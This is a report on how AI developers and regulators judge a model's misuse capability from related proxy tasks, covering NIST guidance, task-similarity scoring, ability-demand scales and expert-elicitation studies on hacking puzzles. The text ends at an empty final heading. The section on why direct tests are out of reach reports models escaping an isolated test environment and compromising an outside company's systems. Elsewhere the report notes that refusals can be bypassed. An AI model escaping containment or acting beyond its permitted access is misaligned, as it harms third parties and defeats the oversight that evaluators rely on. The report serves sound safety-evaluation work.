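# Judging an AI model's capability for misuse from related tasks that use similar skills

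## Why misuse tasks are judged from related tasks

Companies that build AI models, and the government bodies that oversee them, test the models before release to find out whether a malicious person could use them to do serious harm, such as making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer networks, or producing sexual abuse imagery. The most informative test would be to give the model the harmful task itself. Evaluators can rarely do that, so they test the model on a related task and reason from the result. For example, a model that is good at finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory work may also be good at finding them in work on a dangerous pathogen. How likely this is depends on how much skill the two kinds of work have in common.

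*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, 2025) is a voluntary guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Appendix C covers tasks that experts believe involve similar skills to a harmful one. The institute writes there, "The quality of inference depends on the degree of similarity." When the tasks are only distantly related, it says, evaluators may use the result only for purposes that tolerate a large error, such as setting a conservative bound on what the model can do.

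### What evaluators measure

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The simplest kind is a written exam with an answer key. In more realistic ones the model works inside a computer environment, where it can run code and use tools, or advises a person at a laboratory bench while evaluators check whether the procedure worked. The task that a malicious actor would want the model to do, or to help with, is the misuse task. Any task that evaluators test in its place is a proxy task. (The institute also writes of "proxy models", which are existing models that resemble a new one. That is a comparison between models and a different matter.)

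A score depends partly on how hard the evaluators try. The same model may fail a task when simply asked to do it, but succeed with a better prompt, suitable tools or further training. Trying to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to push elicitation as far as they can, and to allow for any gap between their own effort and what a real attacker could put in. A low score on a proxy task can therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluators failed to elicit it, even if the proxy task was well chosen.

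Most misuse involves a person as well as a model, so it matters how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they have. This difference is called uplift, and its size depends heavily on the baseline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains uplift as help beyond what the person already knows. The institute's baseline also includes other tools an attacker could use, such as older models, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little. To measure uplift, researchers study people attempting a task with the model's help. The institute considers this the only directly meaningful measure for work that can't be neatly divided between the model and the person.

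### Why the direct test is often out of reach

Some direct tests are too dangerous. Testing whether a model could help a novice make a weapon would require letting a novice try, and a successful test would produce a weapon. The institute gives the milder example of an attempt to develop a volatile substance. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in the center's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after recent accidents evaluators should not try to make them do so.

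In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped the isolated test environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. If a model is capable enough, a task chosen as a substitute for misuse can therefore lead to actual misuse.

Other direct tests are illegal. The law generally forbids making sexual abuse imagery of children, even for testing, so evaluators have to get what evidence they can from how a model handles lawful material. Breaking into a stranger's network is also a crime, but a network's owner can give permission for a test.

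Related tasks are also used because laboratory studies require participants, equipment, supervision and time. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that people with the right expertise are scarce, and that those who understand weapons development keep some of what they know secret. It also wants developers to test a model during training, after training and again once it is part of a product. Developers can run an automated exam at each of these stages, which they mostly cannot do with a wet-lab trial (one with real biological materials).

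### Five relations between the test and the misuse

Proxy tasks vary widely in how much they can reveal about a model's capability for misuse. In Appendix C, the institute sorts measured tasks by how they relate to the misuse task. The examples below are based on the institute's, described in general terms.

| Relation to the misuse task | Harmless example | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
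| Close match | The model tries to break into a real computer system with the owner's permission | A direct reading of performance |
| Safe proxy | The model helps someone produce a harmless biological agent that shares properties with a dangerous one | A nearly direct reading, if the change removed the danger and nothing else |
| Subtask | Novices use the model for one difficult step of a laboratory protocol | Failure at the step is strong evidence against success at the whole |
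| Similar capabilities | Researchers study how models perform in ordinary biology laboratories | An inference as good as the tasks are alike |
| Simpler task | The model looks for security flaws in short snippets of code | Failure suggests that the model would also fail on realistic software |

Tasks that use "similar capabilities" are the related tasks in the strict sense, and they differ from subtasks and simpler tasks in how they are linked to the misuse task. If a subtask is a step the attacker must get through, the chance of completing the whole job cannot be higher than the chance of completing that step. The chance for the whole job can be much lower, since a model that manages each of five independent steps 80 percent of the time gets through all five only about a third of the time. A simpler task is useful because experts can be fairly sure that it is easier than the misuse task,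 even when they cannot say exactly how the two relate. Ordinary laboratory biology is neither a step in making a weapon nor plainly easier or harder than making one, so the two are linked only by somebody's judgement that they draw on the same skills.

DualChem, a recent chemistry test, has the same structure. Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models), made it with the institute's successor body. FedScoop reported that it has 600 questions with ambiguous uses, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead, explained that a chemist can use the same process to make a good material or a bad one. Scale AI tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 percent correctly. These scores do not show how well a model would do on a harmful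 synthesis or how much it would help a novice, though Sehwag named novice uplift as one of the things her team wanted to study.

The categories are also less distinct than they look in a table. Elsewhere in the same appendix, the institute counts novices' work on laboratory protocols "similar to those needed" for a weapon as possible direct evidence of a model's usefulness to an attacker. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the kind of similarity between a test task and the misuse task allows a direct conclusion or only a rough one.

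### What the rule leaves open

The rule is sensible, but it is only three sentences in a table, and anyone who tries to apply it quickly finds gaps.

The institute gives no measure of similarity. Two tasks can share a subject but call for different actions, or share the actions but differ in subject, and the institute does not say which pair is more similar. It leaves the judgment to "experts" without specifying their field. A virologist knows what the dangerous work demands of a person, while a machine-learning researcher knows more about where models tend to fail, and the two might well disagree about how similar a pair of tasks is for a model.

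There is also no figure for what counts as a "large" error, and no unit for measuring one. As an invented example, suppose a model completes 60 percent of a set of related tasks, and an evaluator concludes that it would complete about 60 percent of the misuse tasks. The inference error is 30 percentage points whether the true rate is 30 percent or 90 percent, but in the first case the evaluator has raised a false alarm, and in the second the evaluator has cleared a dangerous model.

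The rule's most serious gap is probably that it leaves the direction of the bound unclear. "Conservative bound" could mean a level that the model surely reaches or a level that it surely does not exceed. The second reading is more natural in a safety document, because any mistake would then overstate the danger. But similarity between tasks is not enough to establish an upper limit. A model might do worse on the related task than on the misuse task for reasons unrelated to danger, such as an unfamiliar format. An evaluator who wants an upper limit needs a further reason to think that the misuse task is no easier for the model than the related one, and the rule does not include one.

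### From the first draft to the second

The first public draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024), had no scale of relations. Instead, the institute told developers to measure dangerous capabilities directly or to find alternatives that allowed sufficiently reliable inferences. Proxy tasks had to be safe, feasible and "similar enough to allow reliable inferences about the capability of concern".

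The institute warned developers that the model's real dangerous capability might exceed what the proxy task measured, and asked them to adjust their reading of the results accordingly, especially where the proxy differed significantly from the real task. It also wanted them to document how the two tasks were related and to address the possibility that the proxy was the harder one. That possibility is dangerous because a model can fail a hard test and still manage the easier misuse.

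More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent in comments, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the release note for the second draft of January 2025. The new draft had a whole appendix on methods of measurement, which included the five relations. It replaced the standard that proxy tasks had to meet with a sliding scale, on which even a task distantly related to the misuse task has some use. Another part of the appendix still uses the phrase "similar enough", but there the tasks need only be similar enough "to provide some useful signal", chiefly about how one model compares with another. This is a weaker requirement than reliable inference, but arguably easier to justify, because few pairs of tasks had been shown to meet the old standard.

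The second draft's list of recommendations for capability evaluations no longer includes the warning that real capability may exceed the measured one, so a developer who reads only that list will not find the risk stated explicitly. A similar point remains in the practice on red-teaming, where testers play the attacker and try to get past a model's safeguards. Any proxy task used there must be at least as easy as the real harmful outcome. The institute also suggests that developers leave a margin of safety when they decide on release, and a wider one where the risk is more severe or less certain.

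In both drafts, the U.S. AI Safety Institute does caution more generally that a model's performance on one task may be poor evidence of its performance on another, even when the two appear related. Its example is a false alarm, in which a cheap benchmark suggests a dangerous capability that a more rigorous and realistic test does not confirm. This caution is in tension with the rule. If the inference is only as good as the similarity between the tasks, and tasks that look similar may not be, then an expert's impression of similarity is weak evidence until someone has checked it against results.

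### Where the guideline stands

The second draft seems never to have been finalized. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists NIST as processing the responses from that day on. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's web page for such documents, *Guidelines* (2024), also lists it as a second public draft, but the page was last updated in January 2025, before the comment period closed. The rule is thus a proposal within voluntary advice.

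The institute has changed its name twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House has its own voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House settled the text in August 2026 but did not release it.

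New guidance on evaluation has still appeared, mostly on other questions. In January 2026 the center released a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and acknowledged in the announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that such tests cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. One recommendation bears on related tasks: evaluators should record whether a benchmark matches their goal directly or is only a proxy for it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. In August NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a general method for designing assessments of any AI system. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), an international guide to automated testing from July, does not cover how to interpret results. The guidance closest to the subject is a draft on uplift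 studies, which the agency announced on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February.

The center's own researchers consider the underlying question open. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on the center's research blog, says that people stretch some evaluation results beyond the test setting without justification. Its list of open problems includes how far an evaluation of one task or domain carries over to another, and how well measures of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks. An evaluator who relies on a related task has to assume an answer to at least the first.

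## What it means for two tasks to share skills

An evaluator who uses a model's performance on a related task to judge its capability for a misuse task assumes that the two tasks require much the same skills. That assumption is hard to check without a definition of a shared skill.

A task needs a skill at a certain level if someone who had everything else, but fell short of that level, would usually fail. The skill overlap between two tasks is the set of skills that both need, together with the level each task requires. Levels matter because adding up a shop bill and checking the load on a bridge both need arithmetic, but many people who can add up the bill would get the load calculation wrong.

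The definition is harder to apply to AI models because the skills a task needs depend on who performs it and with which tools. A person multiplying two long numbers by hand needs careful arithmetic, whereas a model that can run code only needs to write one line of it. A model that saw a puzzle and its solution during training can also give the right answer without the reasoning a newcomer would need. A list of the skills a task needs therefore applies only to a particular model with particular tools.

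Two tasks can also need the same skills and still differ in difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if every sum is right. A model that gets each sum right 95 percent of the time would pass about 60 percent of the time, although ten sums need no more arithmetic skill than one. Long tasks may also need the skill of coordinating their parts, which short tasks don't, and an evaluator should list that skill like any other.

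A model may help with the related task but refuse the misuse task, even though both need the same skills, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training doesn't remove the skills, so an attacker who gets around the refusal can still use them.

Uplift depends on what people can already do, so when a person and a model work together, the skills that matter most are the ones the person lacks. A related task can therefore be good evidence of how much a model would help one attacker but poor evidence of how much it would help another.

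### What "similar" can mean

People may call two tasks similar because the tasks look alike, because humans use the same skills for both, or because the model uses the same internal abilities for both.

A shared subject, vocabulary or format is a poor guide to whether two tasks use the same skills. One chemistry question might ask for the boiling point of a compound and another how much of the compound a reaction will yield. The questions are worded almost identically, but the first needs recall and the second needs calculation. Seating guests at a wedding and assigning exams to rooms have almost no words in common, but both require fitting people into limited places under constraints.

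Experts who judge that two tasks involve similar skills usually have people in mind, and often draw on their own experience of doing both. Such judgements are well supported for people, because psychologists have more than a century of test results on which human abilities go together. For example, anyone who can do university mathematics can almost certainly add. Language models do not reliably follow this pattern. Zhou and colleagues note that a model may solve extremely hard university problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. They also argue that some standard concepts from human psychology, such as working memory and processing speed, reveal little about AI systems.

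A model's performance on one task directly supports a conclusion about whether it would manage another only if both tasks depend on the same things inside the model. This is more likely if the tasks look alike or if people use the same skills for both, but the evaluator still needs evidence that it is true of the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's rule refers to skills that experts consider similar, which most naturally means similar for people. An evaluator who applies the rule implicitly assumes that the model resembles a person in this respect.

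That assumption is difficult to test, because evaluators mostly cannot observe a model's abilities and have to infer them from its successes and failures.

### When one task's skills contain the other's

Suppose an evaluator could list exactly which skills each task needs. Let R be the set of skills that the related task needs and M the set that the misuse task needs. The conclusions the evaluator can draw depend on whether one set contains the other.

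If the misuse task requires every skill that the related task requires, a model that fails the related task should also fail the misuse task, because it lacks something that both require. For example, a model that cannot explain what a program does is unlikely to find a security flaw in it. Failure on the related task therefore supports an upper bound on the model's capability for misuse. Success is much weaker evidence, because the misuse task also requires skills that the related task does not test. The clearest case is a related task that is a subtask of the misuse task.

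If all of M lies within R, success on the related task supports a lower bound on the model's capability for misuse. For example, a model that finds and repairs a security flaw in a program has shown that it can find one. Failure is only weak evidence that it can't, since the model may have found the flaw but failed to repair it.

Most pairs of related tasks fit neither arrangement, because each task needs some skills that the other does not. Success at one then makes success at the other more likely, and failure makes it less likely, but neither result is conclusive.

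For failure on a related task to support an upper bound, the misuse task must also demand at least as much of every skill in R as the related task does. A model that fails a graduate-level biology exam may still succeed at a misuse task that needs only undergraduate biology, even though both need the same kind of knowledge.

Even with perfect lists of the skills each task requires, what a result on the related task shows about misuse depends on how the model got it. Failure is evidence that the model can't do the misuse task only if the model lacked a skill that the misuse task can't be done without. It may instead have failed because of poor elicitation or an unfamiliar format. Success is evidence that the model can do the misuse task only if it used the shared skills rather than guessing or remembering the answer.

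### Four skills out of five

A high overlap in skills can be badly misleading. In an invented example, breaking into a company's network unnoticed might take five skills: reading technical documentation, planning, writing code, interpreting error messages and avoiding detection. Running the company's servers takes all of these except avoiding detection. By that count the tasks overlap by 80 percent, but a model that can run the servers may still be unable to break in unnoticed.

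Suppose two models both succeed at each of the four shared skills 95 percent of the time, and that the steps are independent. Both models then complete the server work about 81 percent of the time. The break-in also requires avoiding detection, which one model manages 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. The first would complete the break-in about 77 percent of the time and the second about 4 percent.

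An evaluator who sees only the server results cannot tell the models apart. Multiplying the 81 percent score by the 80 percent overlap gives an estimate of 65 percent for both, which is 12 percentage points too low for the stealthy model and 61 points too high for the clumsy one.

The related task can also understate the model's capability for misuse. If the related task is the one with the extra skill, such as operating an awkward web interface that the model manages only 5 percent of the time, the model completes the related task 4 percent of the time and the misuse task 81 percent of the time. An evaluator who relied on the related task would clear a dangerous model, even though the tasks still share four of five skills.

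A system can fail a task even when its average ability exceeds the task's average demand, because one step can be a bottleneck. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, facing a task that requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25, but they predict failure because the task requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2.

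A weak skill may not be a bottleneck if the model can work around it, for example by deriving or looking up a formula it has forgotten. Specialists in psychological testing call skills compensatory when strength in one can make up for weakness in another. An evaluator therefore needs to know which skills the two tasks share and which of the unshared ones the model could do without.

### Describing each task with 18 numbers

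*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score how similar two tasks are. The paper is mainly about measuring uplift, which it defines as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. Researchers would measure uplift on a safe task, then use the similarity score to help decide how far the result carries over to a dangerous one.

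In their example, experts would describe each task with 18 numbers in four groups:

- Four cognitive features: complexity, expertise, type of reasoning and time horizon.
- Six kinds of domain knowledge: programming, chemistry, biology, physics, materials and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving help or access.
- Four resource features: tools, breadth of information, coordination and materials.
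- Four risk features: how detectable and how reversible the activity is, how far it could scale and how immediate it is.

If a and b are the two tasks' ratings on a feature, and w is the weight given to that feature, the similarity score is

S = Σ(w × a × b) ÷ [Σ(w × a) × Σ(w × b)]

where each sum runs over all 18 features. The weights would differ by domain, so that knowledge of biology counts for more in biosecurity than in computer security.

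In a worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues compare a proxy task, designing a protocol for making a harmless protein, with a target task, planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. They report a similarity of 0.78 but do not list the weights they used, and the formula as printed depends heavily on them. Their ratings give a similarity of 0.06 if every weight is 1, and 1.08 if the weights are equal and add up to 1.

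The intended measure was probably something like cosine similarity, a standard measure that always gives two identical lists of numbers a score of 1. With equal weights, the two tasks have a cosine similarity of 0.90. This measure would still need some changes before an evaluator could use it. It includes the four risk features, which are not skills. The two tasks differ most on these features, as one would hope when one task is a safe substitute for the other, so including them lowers a proxy task's score for being safe. Without them, the cosine similarity rises to 0.99.

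A more basic problem is that the score is the same whichever task is the proxy, so it cannot show which task needs all of the other's skills and more. If each skill in the network example counts as 1 when a task needs it and 0 when it doesn't, the cosine is 0.89 whether the extra skill belongs to the misuse task or the related one. The difference matters because an extra skill in the misuse task can cause a false alarm, while an extra skill in the related task can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous capability.

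Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to do more than calculate a similarity score before extending a result to a dissimilar target. Researchers would also have to show that the proxy task predicts performance on tasks within a set range of similarity. They give an out-of-sample R-squared above 0.25 as an example of a strong enough prediction, which means that the prediction accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results that the researchers did not use to build it.

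The appendix sets a looser standard, a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy tasks and uplift on their targets. For a simple straight-line prediction, this means an R-squared (the square of the correlation) of only about 0.06. The correlation also cannot be computed if the data include the case the paper treats as most alarming, a novice who could not do the task at all without the model. Performance without the model is then zero, which makes the uplift ratio infinite.

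The paper then estimates how likely a proxy task is to meet the standard, given its similarity to the target. Using numbers assumed for illustration, it calculates a probability of 88 percent for a similarity of 0.78. The same numbers would give 68 percent for a similarity of zero, so they cannot be close to right for real tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe all of this as an unvalidated example. They expect domain experts and experiments to determine the features and weights, and they suggest that later versions could learn the weights from data. They also suggest adding a measure of how similar the two tasks' written descriptions are. That would bring back similarity of appearance, which did poorly when Zhou and colleagues tested a simple version of it.

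### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Zhou and colleagues use a fixed set of general abilities. They rate how much of each ability a task requires, estimate how much of each a model has, and use both to predict the model's success on the task. They do not compare tasks with each other.

Eleven of the 18 scales are for cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five are for knowledge, both everyday and in the natural, applied, formal and social sciences. The other two are for how unusual a task is and how long it takes, both of which can make a task harder without requiring more skill. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the right answer.

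Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". In one puzzle, Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might rate a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer correctly with each step up a scale. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

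The scales therefore start from what makes tasks similar for people. The abilities come partly from human psychology, and the levels depend on how many people could do the task. The scales had to be tested to see whether they also capture what matters for a model's performance.

OpenAI's GPT-4o model does the rating. It reads a question along with written instructions for one scale, which include three sample questions for each level, and picks a level. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of the questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally consider 0.7 good.

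Fifteen language models then answered the questions. The paper defines a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it has an even chance of success on a task that demands no more than that level on any other scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest of those questions hundreds of times in the test would lower its average to below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3.

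A percentage score on a related task has the same weakness, since it depends on how hard the evaluator made the questions. Differences in difficulty may also explain some disputes about AI. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, claims about whether AI can reason contradict each other because they rely on tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities.

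### How well the ratings predict success

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict from the 19 numbers whether the model would answer a given question correctly. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The other was a small language model that they trained further to make these predictions.

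The results below are averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. They are measured in AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that a model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
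|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The three programs do about equally well on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar benchmarks the word embeddings are no better than guessing, while the demand ratings are still fairly informative. This is decent evidence that an evaluator can learn more about a model from similar demands than from similar wording. The embeddings were an old, simple kind, though, and a modern measure of textual similarity might do better.

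The demand ratings also predicted fairly accurately how often a model would succeed. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average. That figure covers many questions, so the error for a particular kind of task could be much larger.

The predictions worsened more for stronger models, which matter most for misuse. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For o1, a stronger model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the range of demands their questions cover and to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still got many of the level 5 questions right. They tested the December 2024 version of o1. Today's strongest models would cluster even more at the top of the scales, which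 Zhou and colleagues already expected to have to extend.

It is also unclear how much of the predictive power comes from matching particular skills. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. This may be because the ratings mostly capture how hard a question is in general. In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper under the same title. In its supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier statistical studies of how many separate abilities language models have. Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found a single general one.

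If models had one general ability, almost any hard task would be a good related task. But such studies look at which scores rise and fall together across many models, so they can miss a specific skill that one model lacks. The network example shows how much one missing skill can matter.

The revised version also adds comparisons with two other AI raters and with alternative ways of classifying demands, including a single scale of general difficulty. Other researchers have also started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses sixteen of them to choose small sets of test questions, so that evaluators don't have to run whole benchmarks.

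### Using the scales on a misuse task

The method is attractive for evaluating misuse because a rater needs only a description of the task, so nobody has to attempt the misuse task to find out what it demands. An evaluator could rate the misuse task and a related task on the same 18 scales and see which demands more on each. Unlike a single similarity score, these ratings would show whether one task demands at least as much as the other on every scale.

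The existing scales are too coarse for matching ratings to show much about whether two tasks share skills. One scale covers all the natural sciences, including physics, chemistry, biology, astronomy and ecology, so a question about stars and a question about viruses can have identical ratings. No scale covers manual laboratory skill. If the bottleneck in a misuse task is a skill that has no scale, a related task can match it on all 18 scales and still lead the evaluator to misjudge the model's capability for misuse.

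The test questions also differ from most misuse in form. Zhou and colleagues chose text questions with a single checkable answer and left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones. They acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve interaction or decisions that adapt to events. Breaking into a network involves both and can take many steps.

Getting the ratings could also be difficult. GPT-4o gave no usable rating for 0.9 percent of the questions, sometimes because OpenAI's moderation filters flagged them. These questions came from ordinary benchmarks, so descriptions of weapons work would probably trigger the filters far more often. An evaluator would then need human experts or a rater without such filters.

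## How experts judge the overlap, and how accurate they are

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's rule rests on what experts believe about the similarity of two tasks, so it is only as good as those beliefs. Similarity scores and demand ratings can help an expert compare the tasks, but someone still has to decide what a result on one implies about the other. Collecting such judgements in an organised way is called expert elicitation. (It is unrelated to eliciting a model's best performance.)

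### What an expert is asked

Ideally, an expert lists the skills each task needs and the level of skill required. The expert then estimates how likely a model is to complete the misuse task if it succeeds at the related task, and how likely if it fails.

Experts need to estimate how likely a model is to be capable of the misuse both if it passes the related task and if it fails. Suppose an expert thinks that a model which passes an exam in laboratory troubleshooting has a 60 percent chance of being able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. If a model which fails has a 55 percent chance, the exam result is little evidence either way. If a model which fails has a 5 percent chance, failure is strong evidence that the model is not capable of the misuse.

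The expert should also say how sure they are, usually by giving a range and the chance that the truth lies within it. An expert is well calibrated if the ranges they give with 80 percent confidence contain the truth about 80 percent of the time. An evaluator who wants an upper bound needs the top of the range more than the best guess.

Researchers often skip the list of skills. They describe a test task, ask the expert to imagine a model that can solve it, and ask for the probability of some harmful outcome. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) encourages experts to infer what broader capabilities such a model would have, instead of focusing on the specific skills the task requires. This makes the question easier to answer, but when two experts disagree, it may be unclear whether they disagree about the tasks or about AI models.

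### A structured elicitation, step by step

Most structured elicitations derive from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The studies below use a variant called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which works roughly as follows.

1. The organisers give every expert the same description of the tasks, with any relevant statistics and past incidents. Each expert then makes an estimate alone, so that nobody starts from a colleague's number. In the fuller version, this consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them.
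2. The experts write down their reasons, which often reveal that two people have understood the question differently.
3. The experts see each other's estimates and discuss them. The aim is to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree.
4. Each expert makes a revised estimate.
5. The organisers combine the revised estimates, for example by taking the mean or the median.

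Combining estimates helps only if the experts make different mistakes. Suppose that the errors of n experts all have variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

If five experts make unrelated errors, the typical error of their average estimate is 45 percent of a single expert's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 77 percent, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 71 percent. Averaging would not reduce an error caused by a false belief about AI models that all the experts share. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it can also raise the correlation if the experts adopt each other's reasons.

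### Five hacking puzzles and one question about malware

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this procedure on a cybersecurity benchmark in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Most of them worked at SaferAI, which studies AI risk. Their pilot study is small, but they published every expert's estimates, so readers can see how the judgements formed.

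In the scenario, a cybercrime group attacks a large American company by tricking an employee into giving it access and then installing malware. The experts judged only the malware step. They started from professional forecasters' estimate that the group had a 25 percent chance of success without an AI model. They assumed that the group could get past any refusals and use the model however it liked.

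The related tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. The researchers chose five puzzles related to making malware, from easy to hard:

- It Has Begun: examine a malicious script and find what it hides.
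- Network Tools: find and use a memory flaw in a program.
- Unbreakable: get a command past a program's restrictions on input.
- Just Another Pickle Jail: escape from a restricted programming environment.
- Frog WAF: get past a firewall that protects a web application.

For each puzzle, experts estimated how likely the group would be to create malware with the model's help if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve.

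The researchers invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop, and nine attended. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers later excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. That left seven experts for the first two puzzles and five for the other three. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read it and make an estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

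The table gives the estimated chance of success in percent. The group averages are calculated from the individual estimates.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Range before discussion | Range after discussion | Group A's average after | Group B's average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 25–75 | 25.5–30 | 28 | 27 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 25–55 | 27–45 | 42 | 28 |
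| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50 | 30–45 | 39 | 30 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 32–60 | 33–60 | 58 | 33 |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 37–75 | 38–75 | 72 | 38 |

Discussion helped most on the easiest puzzle, where one expert lowered their estimate from 75 percent to 30. It did little for the hardest, where nobody changed their estimate by more than 5 points. On Just Another Pickle Jail, it widened the gap between the two groups' averages from 18 points to 25. Each group discussed the puzzles only among its own members, so agreement within a group is weak evidence that its estimate is right.

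Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. For the hardest puzzle, the groups differ by 34 points, several times the uplift that the experts attributed to the models of the time.

### Whether solving a puzzle shows wider skill

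The groups mostly disagreed about how much to infer from a solved puzzle. Group A argued that many cybercrime groups have limited technical ability, so a model that can solve complex technical problems would help them a lot. They also thought the harder puzzles were almost as complicated as real malware development. Group B answered that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones. They added that few people know how to use a model effectively for such work.

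Group B argues that the misuse task requires coordinating a long piece of work, a skill the puzzles do not test. Group A could accept that and still expect a large uplift, if the criminals can do the coordinating themselves and lack only the technical skill. The disagreement is therefore partly about the attackers, whom the scenario described only loosely. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had and how well they could use a model.

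The experts' written reasons show two quite different ways of judging. Some experts compared skills. One of them thought a model that could solve Network Tools could help find unknown security flaws but would not help the malware escape detection software. The same expert gave a lower estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools because Unbreakable seemed more tedious than creative, even though it had taken the human team three times as long.

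Other experts judged by how hard the puzzle seemed to them. One found Just Another Pickle Jail very impressive but admitted to not fully understanding each stage. Another rated Frog WAF highly but worried about overestimating it because of their poor grasp of Java, the language it uses. This second way of judging is more worrying, because a puzzle that is hard for the expert may need only a piece of specialised knowledge that the model happens to have.

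The format may also have inflated the later estimates. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimates each time. Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's estimates as a conservative lower bound. Using them makes overstating uplift less likely, but it is a less cautious way to decide whether a model is safe to release than using the other group's estimates.

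### Larger studies

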